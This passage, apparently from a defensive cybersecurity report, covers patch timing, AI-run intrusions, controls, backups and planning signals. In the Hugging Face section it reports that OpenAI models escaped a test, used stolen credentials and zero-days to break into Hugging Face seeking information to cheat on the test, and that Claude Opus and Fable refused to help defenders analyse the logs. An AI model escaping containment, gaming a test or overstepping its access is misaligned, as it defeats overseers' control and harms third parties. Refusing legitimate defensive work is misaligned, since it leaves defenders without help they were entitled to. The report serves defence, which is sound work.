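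Installing updates quickly is also risky, because a faulty update can stop a system just as an attack can. Services such as Autopatch install updates in stages partly to catch faults before they reach every machine. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on the machine. Suppose an update has a 1% chance of causing an outage that costs £50,000, and a day of testing would catch the fault. Testing then saves £500 on average. If a break-in would cost £1 million, the extra day makes sense only when the chance of a break-in during that day is below 0.05%, or one in 2,000.

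For a computer deep inside a company's network, the chance is probably lower than that. For a firewall with an exploit already in circulation, it is probably much higher, so the owner should install the update at once and accept the risk of an outage. A hospital can't accept that risk for a machine that keeps a patient alive, and would do better to disconnect the machine from the rest of the network. Switching systems off can also disrupt services, as Britain's precautionary shutdowns did during Black October, when they took 32 government services offline.

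*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expects AI-enabled attacks to grow because defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Criminals can let an agent try things and see what happens because they don't have to keep anyone's systems running, but a company that lets an agent change its payment system may lose a day's business.

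The NCSC's annual report, published six weeks later, is more hopeful, predicting that defenders will keep a "structural advantage" because they own the network and can monitor and change it. Both positions can be right if the advantage exists only for organisations that use it. Many don't, often because of cost. Horne criticised companies for "doing tech on the cheap" by keeping unsupported systems and postponing upgrades. The British government plans to consult on making technology companies liable for break-ins caused by insecure products, which might shift some of the cost to the businesses that can prevent the flaws.

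### Defences that work against unknown flaws

Some measures limit an attack no matter which flaw the attacker used or who found it. NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI* (2026) calls effective security controls the best line of defence while new flaws keep appearing. The evidence that such controls stop AI-run attacks is encouraging but limited, and it varies by measure.

**Reducing exposure** helps because an attacker can't use a flaw in a page he can't reach. Criminals who used the PHP2Shell flaws against Palo Alto Networks equipment attacked control pages that the owners had left open to the internet. The NCSC suggests putting many internet-facing systems behind an identity check or a company's virtual private network. But the private network's own entry point is exposed to the internet, so the owner has to patch it first.

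Network separation means dividing a network so that an intruder in one part can't easily reach the others. The best available test of a well-secured network is Zero Energy, which AISI designed with the NCSC to follow many recommended practices. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest downloadable model that AISI had tried there, failed in all 12 attempts. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. KBY Technologies puts the median cost per success at $168. On this evidence, good security still holds against models that criminals can download, but perhaps for only one more release lag.

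The test can't show how much the separation contributed, because AISI didn't test the same network without it. A configuration mistake also gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI intended, so the result may understate how well the controls work.

Evidence from real crimes best supports strong login checks. The attackers who broke into 600 firewalls in early 2026 used simple passwords, and a second login step would have stopped them from getting in that way. The NCSC recommends passkeys, which replace the password with a secret stored on the user's device, and a second login step where passkeys aren't possible. Neither helps much once an intruder has stolen the token that keeps a user logged in, as suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters did at more than 40 organisations. Tokens that expire quickly reduce that risk.

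Detection matters more as attacks get faster. Nobody was monitoring Zero Energy, so AISI draws no conclusion about whether the models could have avoided notice. The NCSC thinks such attacks would probably be detectable, but somebody has to respond in time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success took 5 hours and 18 minutes. If a company's staff go home at six on Friday evening and return at nine on Monday morning, its alerts go unread for 63 hours, almost 12 times as long as that attack took.

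Backups let the owner recover from any attack that destroys or locks data, whether a person or an AI carried it out. JadePuffer's victim could recover its data only from backups, because the agent had discarded the key. An intruder with administrator rights may delete the backups too, so at least one copy should be unreachable from the network. The owner should also practise restoring from that copy, because a backup that takes three weeks to restore may not save a business that can survive only one week without its data. Backups don't stop a criminal from publishing stolen data.

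### When the commercial models refused to help

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, they were looking for secret information that would let them cheat on the test, and in one case they combined stolen credentials with zero-days. No criminal was involved, but the incident shows how a real company coped with an attack run by AI.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the intruders got in through a malicious dataset, collected passwords and keys, and spread to several internal clusters of machines over a weekend. A monitoring system that uses AI to separate real warnings from noise detected them, but too late to keep the intrusion to one machine. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

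The security team then had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the commercial models Claude Opus and Fable refused to do it. The team instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and reconstructed the attack in hours, rather than the days it would normally have needed. Running the model in-house also kept the stolen credentials in the logs within the company.

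Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test a capable model that they can run themselves before they need it. This is good advice because they could otherwise discover during an attack that the model is too slow, makes things up or doesn't fit on their hardware. Registering for a provider's trusted-access programme in advance might avoid the refusals too, but the logs would still go to another company.

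One successful use doesn't show that open models are generally good at this work. Hugging Face is also unusually well placed to run them, although GLM-5.2 may not require a data centre. One commenter on the company's post wrote that four Sparks, small desktop machines, can run it well enough for this kind of analysis without great expense. Another asked whether Qwen 3.6 27B, a much smaller open model, would be enough for a firm with less hardware. Compressed to 4 bits per parameter, that model would take up about 14 gigabytes, which fits in a good laptop's memory. The Hugging Face case doesn't show whether a model of that size could keep track of 17,000 events.

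AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, a summary of joint work with the NCSC, covers using AI to harden systems and detect threats as well as to investigate attacks. Finding flaws in their own code is probably the safest way for defenders to start, because a person can check each result before changing anything. An agent that blocks users or shuts down servers by itself can do more damage when it is wrong.

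### Large firms and small ones

Large organisations can do more with the delay. They are more likely to get into an access programme, they can pay people to watch alerts at night, and some can run their own models. But they have more to fix, including old systems that other parts of the business depend on. Their first task is often to find out which systems they have. KBY Technologies recommends listing every system that outsiders can reach, naming someone responsible for each, and marking those that nobody can patch within a day.

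A small firm can't match a large one's staff, but it may have only a few dozen machines and no software of its own. It can let laptops, phones and browsers update themselves, move email and files to a provider that handles the patching, and close any remote access it doesn't use. These steps take days rather than months. The firm then usually has only a router or firewall left to deal with, and perhaps one old program it relies on.

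Small firms used to be partly protected because attacking them by hand was unprofitable. That protection weakens when an AI agent carries out most of the attack. Kimi K3.1 Pro took over AISI's simulated small company in three of ten attempts, starting from inside its network. The NCSC thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British companies' networks, particularly those that don't meet the standards it recommends, such as Cyber Essentials.

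Free help matters most to firms that can't afford their own security team. Britain has allocated £60 million to the first phase of Cyber Shield, a planned national network of AI agents that would detect and block attacks inside organisations. It has also allocated £70 million to a centre that will use AI to look for flaws across critical infrastructure and the wider economy. Neither has a track record yet. In the meantime, a small firm with one free afternoon should probably spend it on login checks and on making a backup and trying to restore it.

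Large firms also have a direct interest in their small suppliers' security, since a gang can reach many customers through one supplier, as n0n did in the shipping industry. A large customer can give each supplier access only to the systems it needs and help it with the fixes.

### Signals that should shorten a plan

A plan that assumes five months of lag needs revising when the facts change. Some of the signals are public, and others come from the organisation's own records:

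| Signal | Position in early December 2026 | What to bring forward |
|---|---|---|
| A downloadable model breaks into a well-secured test network | Kimi K3.1 Pro failed every time on Zero Energy | Replacement of old systems, network separation |
| The measured release lag falls below four months | Just under five months | Every deadline based on the old figure |
| Criminals get an easy tool for turning new fixes into exploits | None publicly known | Same-day patching of everything that faces the internet |
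| Attacks on newly fixed flaws rise sharply | No rise to match the surge in fixes, according to British officials in November | Faster patching inside the network, night-time monitoring |
| A manufacturer announces the end of support for a product in use | Differs by organisation | Its replacement, before the last fix arrives |
| Updates arrive faster than staff can install them | Differs by organisation | Automation, removal of products that nobody needs |
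| A trial restore fails or takes too long | Differs by organisation | Repair of the backups, ahead of other work |

Public signals will tend to come late, because reports can trail the crimes by months and a criminal with a new tool has every reason to keep quiet about it. A few months without bad news are therefore a poor reason to postpone any of this work. An organisation can learn more by measuring its own response times. If it takes three weeks to patch its firewalls, and an exploit can be ready in a day, it is already exposed for 20 days every time a serious flaw is made public.
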